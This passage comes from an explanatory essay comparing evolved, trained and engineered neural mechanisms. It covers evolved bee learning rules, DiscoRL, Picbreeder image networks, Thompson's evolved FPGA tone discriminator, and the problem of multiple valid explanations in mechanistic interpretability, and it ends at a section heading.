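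These inputs report changes in what the bee sees. On landing, the input for the chosen colour drops from 1 to 0, which the network receives as −1. The output neuron's activity is then *R* − *w*, the reward minus the weight for that colour. Inserting these values into the rule gives

- chosen colour: Δ*w* = η[(*C* − *A*)(*R* − *w*) + *D* − *B*]
- other colour: Δ*w* = η[*C*(*R* − *w*) + *D*]

In the successful runs, *A* averaged between −1.0 and −1.7, and the other coefficients were smaller. If *A* is −1 and the rest are 0, the first line becomes η(*R* − *w*). This is the delta rule again, with the reward as the target and the weight as the prediction. It is also a simple case of temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Montague and colleagues had already written a similar rule for a model bee in 1995.

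The evolved rules differ from the handwritten one mainly in the second line, which changes the weight of the colour the bee did not choose. *D* was 0.25 in one evolved bee and −0.04 in another. At a learning rate of 0.8, which is typical of the evolved bees, each landing that gives exactly the reward the bee expected raises the other colour's weight by 0.20 in the first bee and lowers it by 0.03 in the second. The first bee kept exploring, while the second mostly stayed with the better colour.

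Niv and colleagues then offered the bees a choice between flowers that always held 0.5 µl and flowers that held 1 µl half of the time. Both kinds held the same amount on average, but the bees clearly preferred the constant flowers. Real bumblebees behave similarly. In one experiment, they made about 85% of their visits to flowers with a constant 2 µl, and the rest to flowers that held 6 µl a third of the time.

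Economists usually explain such risk aversion with a utility function, in which each extra unit of reward is worth less than the one before. Montague and colleagues had built one into their model. The evolved bees had none, and their preference comes from the way they learn. With the simple rule and a learning rate of 0.8, it works as follows:

1. Both weights are at 0.5, and the bee lands on an empty flower of the variable colour. Its weight drops to 0.5 + 0.8 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.1.
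2. The bee now prefers the constant colour. It rarely visits the variable one, so that weight stays at 0.1.
3. On an occasional visit, the bee finds 1 µl, and the weight jumps to 0.82. The bee then keeps returning to this colour until it meets another empty flower, which takes the weight down to 0.16.

Bad luck has a longer effect than good luck because it stops the bee from collecting new evidence. Niv and colleagues show that the share of visits to the variable colour is 1 divided by the average of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of choosing that colour, given the weight left by the last visit to it. If *p* is 0.9 after a full flower and 0.1 after an empty one, the share is 1/(0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1), or 18%. With a very low learning rate, the weight would stay close to 0.5 and the bee would divide its visits almost equally. They prove that, under mild assumptions about how the bee chooses,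 the variable colour's share is always below half and falls as the learning rate rises.

The researchers also evolved bees in a world without variable flowers, where one colour always held 0.8 µl and the other always 0.3 µl. These bees still preferred constant flowers when they first met variable ones, which suggests that the earlier bees had not simply evolved to distrust variable flowers because they were the worse choice during evolution.

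The proof applies to the simple rule, so a bee with the handwritten rule and no utility function would also avoid risk. Evolution contributed the high learning rate, which helps when the better colour can change without warning. A positive *D* should weaken risk aversion, because the weight of the variable colour then recovers while the bee stays away. The result shows that risk aversion does not require a utility function, but real bees may still have one. Niv and colleagues suggest testing their explanation by checking whether bees that learn faster also avoid risk more.

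### A rule that learns only from punishment

Yaman and colleagues made their evolved rules easier to read by restricting the form the rules could take. Their foraging agent has to switch between green and blue items each season, and every neuron in its network is either active or silent. The two neurons joined by a connection can therefore be in four combinations of states, and each combination can occur with reward or punishment. In each of these eight cases, the rule strengthens the connection, weakens it or leaves it unchanged. This gives 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules, and evolution also sets a learning rate.

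Yaman and colleagues collected the ten best rules from each of 30 runs. The 300 rules belonged to only 15 types, and 164 of them were of the same type, which also scored highest. It makes no changes after a reward, and the following changes after a punishment:

| | Receiver active | Receiver silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sender active | Weaken | Strengthen |
| Sender silent | No change | No change |

This, too, is equivalent to a delta rule. After a punishment, the target for each neuron is the opposite of what it just did. After a reward, the target is what it did, so the error is zero. (The network also rescales each neuron's incoming weights after every change, to keep them from growing without limit.)

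The researchers compared the best evolved rule with several alternatives. The score is the number of correct items minus the number of wrong ones, averaged over the seasons.

| Controller | Score |
|---|---|
| Hand-coded program that knows which items are correct | 67 |
| Network optimised by hill climbing | 59 |
| Best evolved rule | 50 |
| Best evolved rule without the "strengthen" case | 42 |
| Handwritten Hebbian rule | 0.2 |

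Hill climbing makes random changes to a network's weights between trials and keeps those that help, so its final score does not include early mistakes. The evolved rule starts each trial with random weights, and the mistakes it makes while learning lower its score. When the researchers froze the best weights the rule reached during a trial, the network scored 61 in summer and 63 in winter. Choosing the best weights overstates the rule's performance somewhat, but most of the gap between it and hill climbing seems to come from the mistakes it makes while learning.

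The handwritten rule, which many people would try first, uses Hebbian learning and reverses it after punishment. With this rule, the agent collected about as many wrong items as correct ones and hit the walls about 600 times, compared with three to six times per season for the best evolved rule. Yaman and colleagues suggest that the network forgets what it has learned if the rule keeps changing the weights after success. This problem is worse in this task because the agent is rewarded for every straight step through empty space.

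The handwritten rule had a learning rate of 0.01, and it is unclear whether the researchers tuned that value. But evolution could have produced the same rule with any learning rate, and the rule does not appear among the 300 best.

Evolved rules do not always learn only from punishment. In a second task, the agent had to catch moving prey and escape from predators. All six types of rule that evolved there also changed weights after rewards, and their learning rates were about ten times higher than in the first task. The best rule scored 32, compared with 42 for hill climbing.

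### A rule found by gradient descent

Researchers have also evolved rules for larger reinforcement-learning agents. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) describes a search that started with human-designed algorithms, including DQN, which trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action. After tens of thousands of mutations, the search produced DQNReg, one of two results the paper highlights, which is DQN with an extra term. As with Chalmers's formula, the starting point probably explains much of the resemblance to human-designed rules.

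DiscoRL is less like a human design, and it did not evolve. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe it in *disco rl*, the web page for their article in *Nature*. The rule is itself a neural network, which starts with random weights and improves as follows:

1. Many agents interact with their own environments. Each agent chooses actions and also produces a list of predictions, to which the researchers assign no meaning.
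2. The rule network reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and sets targets for its future actions and predictions.
3. The agent's weights change so that its outputs move towards these targets.
4. The program measures how well the agents perform, calculates how each weight of the rule network affected this through the agents' updates, and adjusts those weights to improve performance.

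The last step applies gradient descent to the learning rule. All the agents in the population share one rule, and nothing copies, mutates or selects competing rules. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, writes that DiscoRL "evolved" its rules, but uses the word loosely.

A human-written rule usually specifies what the agent should predict, most often the total reward it can expect. Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL's predictions also contain information about upcoming large rewards and about the future entropy of the agent's policy, which is higher the more evenly the agent spreads probability across its actions. An estimate of total reward does not contain this information. Ignoring any discount for delay, it is the same for one reward of 10 as for ten rewards of 1.

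According to Luo, this analysis covers Disco57, the version that learned from 57 Atari games, but not the stronger Disco103, which learned from 103 environments. Luo investigated a different part of Disco103, the memory that its rule network carries from one update to the next, by resetting it to zero after every update. This method is similar to clamping neurons in evolved controllers. In a simple game called Catch, agents with the memory intact learned well when Luo multiplied all rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory, they learned well only with factors from 1 to 1,000.

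Luo also transplanted memories between agents. When rewards were multiplied by 0.001, an agent given a memory formed under the same rewards scored about 0.9 out of 1. An agent given a memory formed under rewards a million times larger scored 0.53 if the memory could keep changing, and 0.02 if Luo held it fixed. This is good causal evidence that the memory helps the rule adjust to the size of the rewards. The memory is not always necessary, though, because resetting it did not narrow the range of usable reward sizes in a small version of the game Breakout.

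Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matches or beats the best existing algorithms on several demanding benchmarks. But in *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small networks on six games for 4 million steps each and found that DQN scored higher than Disco103 on four of them. The two results are compatible because DiscoRL's Atari tests used much larger networks that learned from images for 200 million steps.

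Gaspard also used the DiscoRL method to train a new rule on 16 randomly generated games. The rule came close to DQN on those games but scored below it on all six human-designed ones. Too little variety in the training games may be the reason, as in Chalmers's runs with few tasks, but the training was also far shorter than DiscoRL's, and Gaspard cannot separate the two explanations.

In *AutoHebb*, Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026) wrote a Hebbian learning rule by hand, with a modulatory signal like the one in Soltoggio and colleagues' maze networks. They then used gradient descent to set the fixed weights of a small control network that produces the signal. They report that they could translate the resulting networks into explicit algorithms.

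## Evolved, trained and engineered solutions to the same task

In most of the earlier cases, the evolved and designed mechanisms differed somewhat in what they could do. Togelius's evolved switch, for instance, could not re-learn, while the association Togelius had expected could. This makes it hard to tell whether a difference in wiring comes from how a solution arose or from what it does. Two other comparisons hold the function fixed. One compares evolved networks with trained networks that have the same output, and the other compares an evolved circuit with what an engineer would build for the same job. Neither involves learning during an agent's life, so they can't show how a network learns from reward, but they show more clearly what difference a solution's origin makes.

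### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder was a website where people selectively bred images. A visitor saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and received a new generation of mutated offspring. Visitors could publish images they liked for others to breed further. The site had no overall goal, and its users found thousands of recognisable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

A small network draws each image. It takes a pixel's two coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and returns the pixel's colour, so running it for every pixel produces the whole picture. Its neurons use a mixture of activation functions, such as a sine, which produces repeating patterns, and a bell-shaped Gaussian, which produces symmetrical ones. The site bred the networks with a version of NEAT, the algorithm used to evolve Stanley and colleagues' foraging robots, but users' choices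 replaced the fitness score.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared three of these networks with trained ones. They converted each evolved network into a regular layered form that performs exactly the same computation, then gave the layered network random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. After 100,000 steps, the trained networks drew practically the same pictures as the evolved ones. Each pair had the same layers and types of neuron, so the trained network could in principle have ended up with the evolved network's weights.

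### The same skull from two different networks

The inputs cover every pixel, so a researcher can also draw any single neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the output. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the network's neurons produce only 24 different pictures. In the trained network, the pictures are irregular patchworks, and their two sides match only in the final layer.

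In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorts the skull without any recognisable pattern and nearly always breaks its symmetry. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, a 2025 theory paper, notes more generally that two representations can be equivalent in everything we observe and still differ when we intervene.

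A small example with invented wiring shows how this can happen. Suppose a picture has two bright eyes, at *x* = −0.5 and *x* = 0.5. Picbreeder's Gaussian function is 2e^(−*x*²) − 1, which is 0.56 at both positions. If one neuron computes this function and connects to the brightness output with weight 1, both eyes have a brightness of 0.56. Raising the weight to 1.5 brightens both to 0.84. Now suppose a separate neuron draws each eye, with an activity of 0.56. The eyes look the same as before, but raising one neuron's weight to 1.5 brightens only one eye.

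Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation fractured, because the network encodes a single concept in separate pieces that do the same job. They call a network entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. In the trained apple network, for example, weights that change the size of the apple also change its stem, whereas the evolved network has a weight that swings only the stem. A fractured entangled representation has both faults. In a unified factored representation, the network encodes each important function once and keeps independent functions apart. Kumar and colleagues treat this as an ideal that the evolved networks approach.

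The researchers tested two alternative explanations for the disorder in the trained networks. The first was that the unusual mixture of activation functions caused it, but networks with a standard function were also disorderly. The second was that the trained networks were orderly in combinations of neurons rather than in single ones, but examining the combinations that accounted for most of the activity made the pictures only slightly tidier. The researchers also changed groups of weights in random directions, and again the evolved skull changed in meaningful ways while the trained one became distorted.

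The main weakness is that people judged orderliness by eye, on three well-known images. The researchers chose which weight changes to print, although they tried to show both kinds of network at their best and published the full set. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) replaced human judges with a vision-language model. They altered each non-zero weight in turn and asked the model whether the picture still showed a skull, butterfly or apple. In trained networks that they had thinned out with three standard methods, no weight passed the test.

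### Evolution, open-ended selection or order?

An earlier experiment suggests that evolution alone is not enough to produce the order. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six images from Picbreeder and tried to evolve them again with the same software, but replaced the users with a fitness score based on similarity to the target image. Each run had a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations.

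| Target | Successful runs | Generations (original) | Connections (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shape | 14 of 20 | 3,774 (1) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 (12) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 (12) | 24 (16) |
| Warped pattern | 0 of 20 | – (5) | – (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | – (90) | – (75) |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | – (74) | – (57) |

*Averages over successful runs, with the figures for the Picbreeder originals in brackets.*

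Woolley and Stanley argue that a fixed target rewards any small patch that increases resemblance to it, so the network becomes a collection of patches. A fixed target also penalises the images that lead to it. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and none of these would score well as a skull.

The failures are better evidence for this than the larger networks are. In the failed runs that Woolley and Stanley show, the skull networks ended up with 22 to 29 connections, about half as many as the original. Networks for the simple shape reached nearly the same size. The number of connections may therefore depend more on the algorithm's settings and the length of the runs than on how evolution built the picture. The researchers also did not draw the individual neurons, so the experiment does not show whether the re-evolved networks were fractured in the same way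 as the trained ones.

Kumar and colleagues put more weight on the order of discoveries. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, well before anything looked like a skull, and the later images inherited it. Gradient descent optimised directly for the skull and fitted both sides at once. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) provides separate evidence that order matters in trained networks. It reports that the order in which a network learned features biased how it represented them, even when the experiments tried to give those features equal roles in the network's computation.

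Order and open-ended selection are hard to separate in Picbreeder. People like symmetrical images and were free to pick them, so symmetry came early. NEAT may also have helped by starting with small networks that can draw only simple patterns. Training a network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors, one after another, could help separate these causes. If order is enough, the network's neurons should become symmetrical without evolution or human selection.

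*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new version of Picbreeder in which AI agents, instead of people, select the images. According to Sakana AI's summary, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the agents often notice interesting patterns but are more likely than people to get trapped in them. The project aimed to recreate Picbreeder's conditions, not the quality of its networks. Still, drawing the neurons of the networks the agents bred would help show how much of the order depends on human taste.

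### Getting order from gradient descent

Two studies from 2026 suggest that gradient descent can also produce orderly networks with some help. When Do and colleagues kept an evolved network's sparse wiring but randomized its weights, training sometimes produced partly symmetrical neurons. They then developed a method that starts with a densely connected network and repeatedly removes neurons that closely resemble others in the same layer. Some weights in the resulting networks passed the vision-language model's test, but only if the network had a suitable number of layers. Adding or removing layers quickly lowered the score. Do and colleagues report that training never reached the evolved solution, even though it was available.

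Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed what the training rewards. In one version of their method, a second network compresses each neuron's picture into two numbers and then rebuilds it. The first network is penalised for whatever the second fails to rebuild, and since regular pictures are easier to compress, this pushes its neurons towards regularity. The trained butterfly networks became visibly more symmetrical, though not from every random start, and they drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. Two of the researchers, Lehman and Stanley, had also worked on the 2025 comparison, which suggested that open-ended search might be the key to such regularity, but the new paper concludes that it may not be necessary.

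The neuron pictures alone are weak evidence for this conclusion, because the penalty directly rewards regular pictures. The researchers also tested whether regularity helps a network to generalise. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on half of the 9,312 division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, and measured how many training steps it needed to solve 99% of the rest. With weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, the median was 98,000 steps. Adding the penalty to the transformer's attention weights worked best, reducing the median to 8,000. The version closest to the butterfly experiment needed 48,000, and one of its eight runs did not finish within the limit. Regularity therefore appears to help in this task, but the largest gain came from regularising attention weights, which the picture networks don't have.

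Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models also have fractured entangled representations. As evidence, they report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Such errors fit the hypothesis but don't show how the models represent the task internally. Each picture network also learned only one image, and the researchers leave open whether a network trained on many skulls would encode symmetry once.

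### A chip that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, gave evolution even more freedom by letting it configure a real chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which he first presented in 1996. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of cells that software can rewire. Each cell can act as a simple logic gate and exchanges signals with its four neighbours. The experiment used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, and a 1,800-bit genome set the cells' functions and connections.

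The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. With a clock, the circuit could easily have timed the input by counting the clock's regular pulses. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

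The algorithm loaded each of 50 genomes onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, each at one of two frequencies. A genome scored higher the more its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. In earlier experiments, Thompson had only checked whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, and nothing useful evolved. With the finer score, the best circuit after 220 generations mostly copied its input. After about 4,100 generations, which took less than three weeks, the output had no visible errors.

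To isolate the working part, Thompson first traced the connections and found that only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. A program then clamped randomly chosen cells one after another and kept each clamp that did not lower the score. Some clamps did too little harm to measure individually but noticeable harm together, so Thompson had to check these by watching the output for several minutes. This process left 32 cells.

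Some of these cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. In one case, the damage was severe even though the output of the cell's logic gate was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, which a wiring diagram does not show.

### A timer with no visible activity

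In 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell published a closer analysis of the circuit. They found that it measures how long the input stays high in each cycle, which is 0.5 milliseconds for the slow tone and 0.05 for the fast one. It works as follows:

1. The input goes high. Within 20 nanoseconds, this breaks all the feedback loops except one, which holds the output steady.
2. While the input stays high, the circuit is completely still.
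3. The input goes low, and a group of cells starts to oscillate. The first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation depend on how long the input was high.
4. The other cells turn the difference into a high or low output within 200 nanoseconds, and the output loop holds it until the end of the next pulse.

This explains the unconnected cells. They all lie on or beside the paths that carry the oscillating signals, and the delays along these paths are critical. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays in a simulation, the effects resembled those of interfering with the cells.

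The researchers could not explain how the circuit records the length of the pulse, because nothing in it appeared to be active during the pulse. Its power consumption dropped to the resting level, and they found no activity when they monitored at least one signal in every loop and used a detector they had built for extremely short pulses. The circuit could not do the task in simulation or when rebuilt from separate chips, so the memory seems to depend on a physical property of the original chip. Their best guess was a tiny unintended capacitance that slowly charges or discharges, but they could not confirm it.

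The circuit's ancestry supported the same conclusion. The first ancestor that responded to the length of a pulse had the same logic diagram as its parent, which did not. The mutations had changed only details that should make no difference to a digital circuit, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

A circuit with feedback loops might run correctly for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, which short fitness tests would not reveal. Even with only a partial explanation of this circuit, Thompson and Layzell could judge such a failure very unlikely, because the circuit returns to the same logical state in every cycle.

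### How an engineer would build it

Engineers divide a circuit into parts, limit how the parts can affect each other, and combine them level by level. To tell the two tones apart, they would probably count clock pulses while the input is high. With a 40 kHz clock, the count would be about 2 for the fast tone and 20 for the slow one, so the counter could signal the slow tone when it reaches 8. Anyone could check this design on paper, and it would work on every chip of the same type.

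But this comparison gives the engineer a clock, which the evolved circuit did not have. Without one, an engineer could connect three inverting cells in a ring, which would oscillate with a period of about 30 nanoseconds. The count would then be about 1,700 for the fast tone and 17,000 for the slow one, and a 12-bit counter, which overflows at 4,096, could separate them. Each bit normally needs at least two cells, so the counter and the ring would need at least 27 cells, plus more to reset the counter and store the result. Thompson claims that the evolved circuit uses significantly less silicon than a human design would, but concedes that a brilliant designer might prove this wrong. By this rough estimate, the evolved circuit is probably smaller, but not necessarily by much.

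It is also much more sensitive to its surroundings. At 31 °C, close to the temperature during evolution, it handled both tones perfectly. Its output became unsteady for the fast tone at 43 °C and for the slow tone at 23.5 °C. A digital circuit normally works unchanged until it reaches its temperature limit, then fails abruptly.

When Thompson moved the best circuit to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. It also did worse on a second chip of the same type. Like the foraging robot that needed the wall of its arena, the circuit relied on something outside its wiring diagram. But another member of the final population was almost perfect in the new corner, and after 100 more generations there the best circuit was perfect again. Thompson planned to test every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that circuits that depended on one chip would score badly.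 The sensitivity may come more from the narrow test conditions than from evolution as a method.

Evolved solutions can therefore be more orderly than trained ones and less orderly than engineered ones. Nobody selected for internal order in either experiment, because Picbreeder's users saw only pictures and Thompson's score measured only voltages. But Picbreeder's users kept changing goals, and Kumar and colleagues argue that this kind of search favours easily adapted networks, whose weights have separate and regular effects. Thompson's circuits evolved towards one fixed goal on one chip, and selection favoured cells that helped through stray electrical effects as much as cells that helped through their wires.

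## How far an explanation of a small network can be trusted

Researchers who explain an evolved controller have no designer's plan to check their explanation against. They can instead study a network small enough for a computer to test every possible explanation and count how many fit. They can also try their methods on a machine that people designed, because engineers already know how it works.

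### 59 circuits for one small task

The XOR function returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compute it, typically with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They defined an explanation as a circuit together with an interpretation. They then counted the explanations that met the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks.

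A circuit is a part of the network that includes at least one path from input to output. To test a circuit, the researchers deleted all other neurons and connections and ran what was left. If it still computed XOR without error, they called the circuit perfect.

An interpretation is a claim about what the neurons in a circuit compute. It assigns each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and a threshold that converts the neuron's activity to 0 or 1. The interpretation is consistent if these values always match the gates. For example, a neuron labelled AND must have the value 1 when both neurons that feed it have the value 1, and 0 otherwise.

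In one network, an exhaustive search found 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 consistent interpretations, or nearly 2,000 per circuit.

### Two readings of the same neurons

A smaller, invented network shows how two interpretations can both fit. Its neurons work like the toy robot's, with activity limited to between 0 and 1. It has two inputs, A and B, and two hidden neurons, P and Q. P computes 0.5A + 0.5B, Q computes 0.75A + 0.75B − 0.5, and the output neuron computes 4P − 4Q.

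| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

P and Q each have three levels of activity, so there are two places to put each threshold. This allows two readings:

| | P as OR | P as AND |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for P | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Threshold for Q | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gate for Q | AND | OR |
| Output is on when | P is on and Q is off | Q is on and P is off |
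| Predicted output without Q | On if at least one input is 1 | Never on |

Both readings are consistent for every input. One of the real network's 59 circuits had the same ambiguity, with 24 interpretations. In half of them, one hidden neuron detects that the inputs are not both 1, and its neighbour detects that both are 0. In the other half, the two neurons swap roles.

In the invented network, lesioning Q confirms the "P as OR" reading. Without Q, the output neuron computes 4P, so it is on whenever at least one input is 1, as that reading predicts. Q's connection to the output is also negative, so Q cannot switch the output on. The consistency standard does not capture this evidence because it only compares activities during normal operation.

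However, more than one explanation can be consistent with the results of interventions. In a stricter test, Méloux and colleagues started from 56 logic formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that might carry out each formula's steps. They copied the activity of these neurons from a run with one input into a run with another, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. In the network with 59 circuits, four formulas passed. When they repeated both searches on networks of different sizes, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal match between a formula and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

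The large counts overstate the disagreement, though. Two of the 24 interpretations differ only in whether the output neuron also uses a neuron whose value can never change the result. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so many different explanations can fit it. Networks that had to compute up to four logic functions at once had significantly fewer explanations, so a controller that must handle many situations might have fewer too. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000.

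### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that having several explanations of a network does no harm if each one predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. They cite a dispute over experiments that change a network's internal activity. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such changes can activate normally dormant pathways and create an illusion of understanding. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions under this definition. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group also argued that its explanations remained useful for prediction and manipulation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), however, cautions that an explanation can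 provide useful rules of thumb without being well supported by reality.

How far an explanation can be trusted depends largely on which predictions matter. The "P as AND" reading correctly predicts the output for every input, which is enough for someone who only uses the network, but it would mislead anyone who tried to repair the network.

Researchers could also prefer the simplest explanation, but several may be equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two neurons each copy the input, and the output is on if either neuron is. Either neuron alone is enough to reproduce the output for every input, and neither is a simpler explanation than the other. But if researchers force one neuron on while the input is off, the output comes on, which a circuit containing only the other neuron fails to predict. The correct circuit therefore contains both.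 In a larger network, researchers may not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

Larger networks seem to have the same problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how the language model GPT-2 correctly picks which of two names is the recipient in a sentence. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each did the task perfectly with the rest of the model switched off. The circuits shared only 96 connections.

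Neither circuit is necessarily a backup for the other. When the researchers removed the smaller circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though all but 96 of the larger circuit's connections remained. Either those 96 connections matter a great deal or the rest of the model interferes. The intact network therefore may not rely on a circuit that works in isolation.

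Researchers disagree about whether to aim for full reverse-engineering. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why a Google DeepMind team moved from that goal to work it can test on concrete tasks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal, arguing partly that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

### A chip with a known mechanism

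The Apple I used the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from 1975, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. The Visual6502 team photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run games in simulation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to this simulation while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

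Engineers know what the methods should have found. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and changes the numbers in its registers, which are small storage locations. It does sums in an arithmetic unit that contains adders, which are built from logic gates made of transistors.

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on, which is strictly a form of clamping, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 had no effect when forced on, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors form general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be misleading to call one of those 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", and a list of the transistors that one game needs is unlikely to apply to other games.

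Recording the chip's activity was just as misleading:

- A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording show had no direct role in setting it.
- The average activity of whole regions had rhythms like those in brain recordings. These were by-products of the computation.
- A method that infers influence from timing correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
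- Reducing all the activity to six patterns revealed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but not how the chip carries out an instruction.

Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been easier to interpret if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, and that a researcher who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. They also suggest that methods that search for a hierarchy of parts, or compare several processors, might have done better.

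### Is the chip a fair test?

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that Jonas and Kording's study divided neuroscientists. Anthony Zador largely agreed that current methods might never reveal how the brain computes. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison with brains "provocative, but misleading". Brains have many backup circuits, respond variably to the same situation and rewire themselves as they learn. A chip can run any program loaded into it, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". Sejnowski also argued that methods for understanding an evolved brain would not necessarily work on a designed chip. Jonas and Kording accept many of these differences but reply that most of them should make the chip easier to analyse.

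Evolved controllers fall somewhere in between. Their wiring and weights are the program, so a lesion affects behaviour more directly than it does in the chip. But they can contain backup circuits, which make the results of single lesions less reliable.

The warning about recordings also applies to neural networks. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* describes a trained network in which the activity of the neuron with the smallest output weight fluctuated greatly, but its contribution to the output hardly changed.

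Agreement between methods can also be misleading. In Fakhar and Hilgetag's evolved Space Invaders player, the single lesions that lowered the score most also tended to disturb the correlations between neurons most. However, this disturbance was unrelated to the contributions calculated from combined lesions (the Shapley values).

Four tests can catch many of these errors in a claim about an evolved mechanism.

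### Predict the effect of a lesion

If lesioning a neuron only makes the robot perform worse, the result is consistent with almost any claim about what that neuron does. A useful prediction states, before the lesion, which abilities the robot will lose and which it will keep.

Suppose a researcher claims that neuron M remembers which way to turn in the road sign task, because its activity is 0.6 after a signal on the left and 0.8 after one on the right. If M is set to 0, the robot should drive down the corridor as usual but turn the correct way only half of the time. If it crashes instead, the claim may be wrong, or other neurons may need the steady input of about 0.7 that M normally provides. A better test is to copy M's activity from a left trial into a right trial, which should make the robot turn left if the claim is correct.

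Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a language model on questions about capital cities and found that the effect of a lesion depended heavily on the type of lesion. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but giving them their activity from other questions barely changed that preference. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about a particular question.

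Even a successful prediction about a neuron does not mean that it is the only one responsible. In a second experiment, Yavuz changed the activity of 12 neurons to make three models prefer the answer to the first step of a two-step question. This worked in 28 cases, and for each of them Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the same effect.

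### Rebuild the mechanism by hand

Jonas and Kording describe a demanding standard for understanding part of a system, which is to know its inputs, outputs and workings well enough to replace it with an artificial part. Meeting this standard is often practical for an evolved controller.

Suppose a researcher claims that an evolved robot stops eating because pain switches off a looped neuron. To test this, the researcher builds a second robot with such a neuron, and both robots stop eating after 20 steps of pain. When the pain signal is shortened, the second robot stops after a single step, but the evolved one keeps eating unless the pain lasts at least five steps. The explanation therefore leaves out whatever makes the evolved robot slower to respond. Comparing scores alone would not have revealed this, since both robots score the same when pain always lasts 20 steps.

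If a hand-built network matched the evolved one's behaviour perfectly, that would show that the mechanism is sufficient, but not that the evolved network uses it. For example, someone could build a working XOR network from the "P as AND" reading even if the evolved network worked differently. A stricter test is to replace the original part of the evolved network with the hand-built one, as Aharonov-Barki and colleagues did with their model of the command neuron.

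### Vary the surroundings

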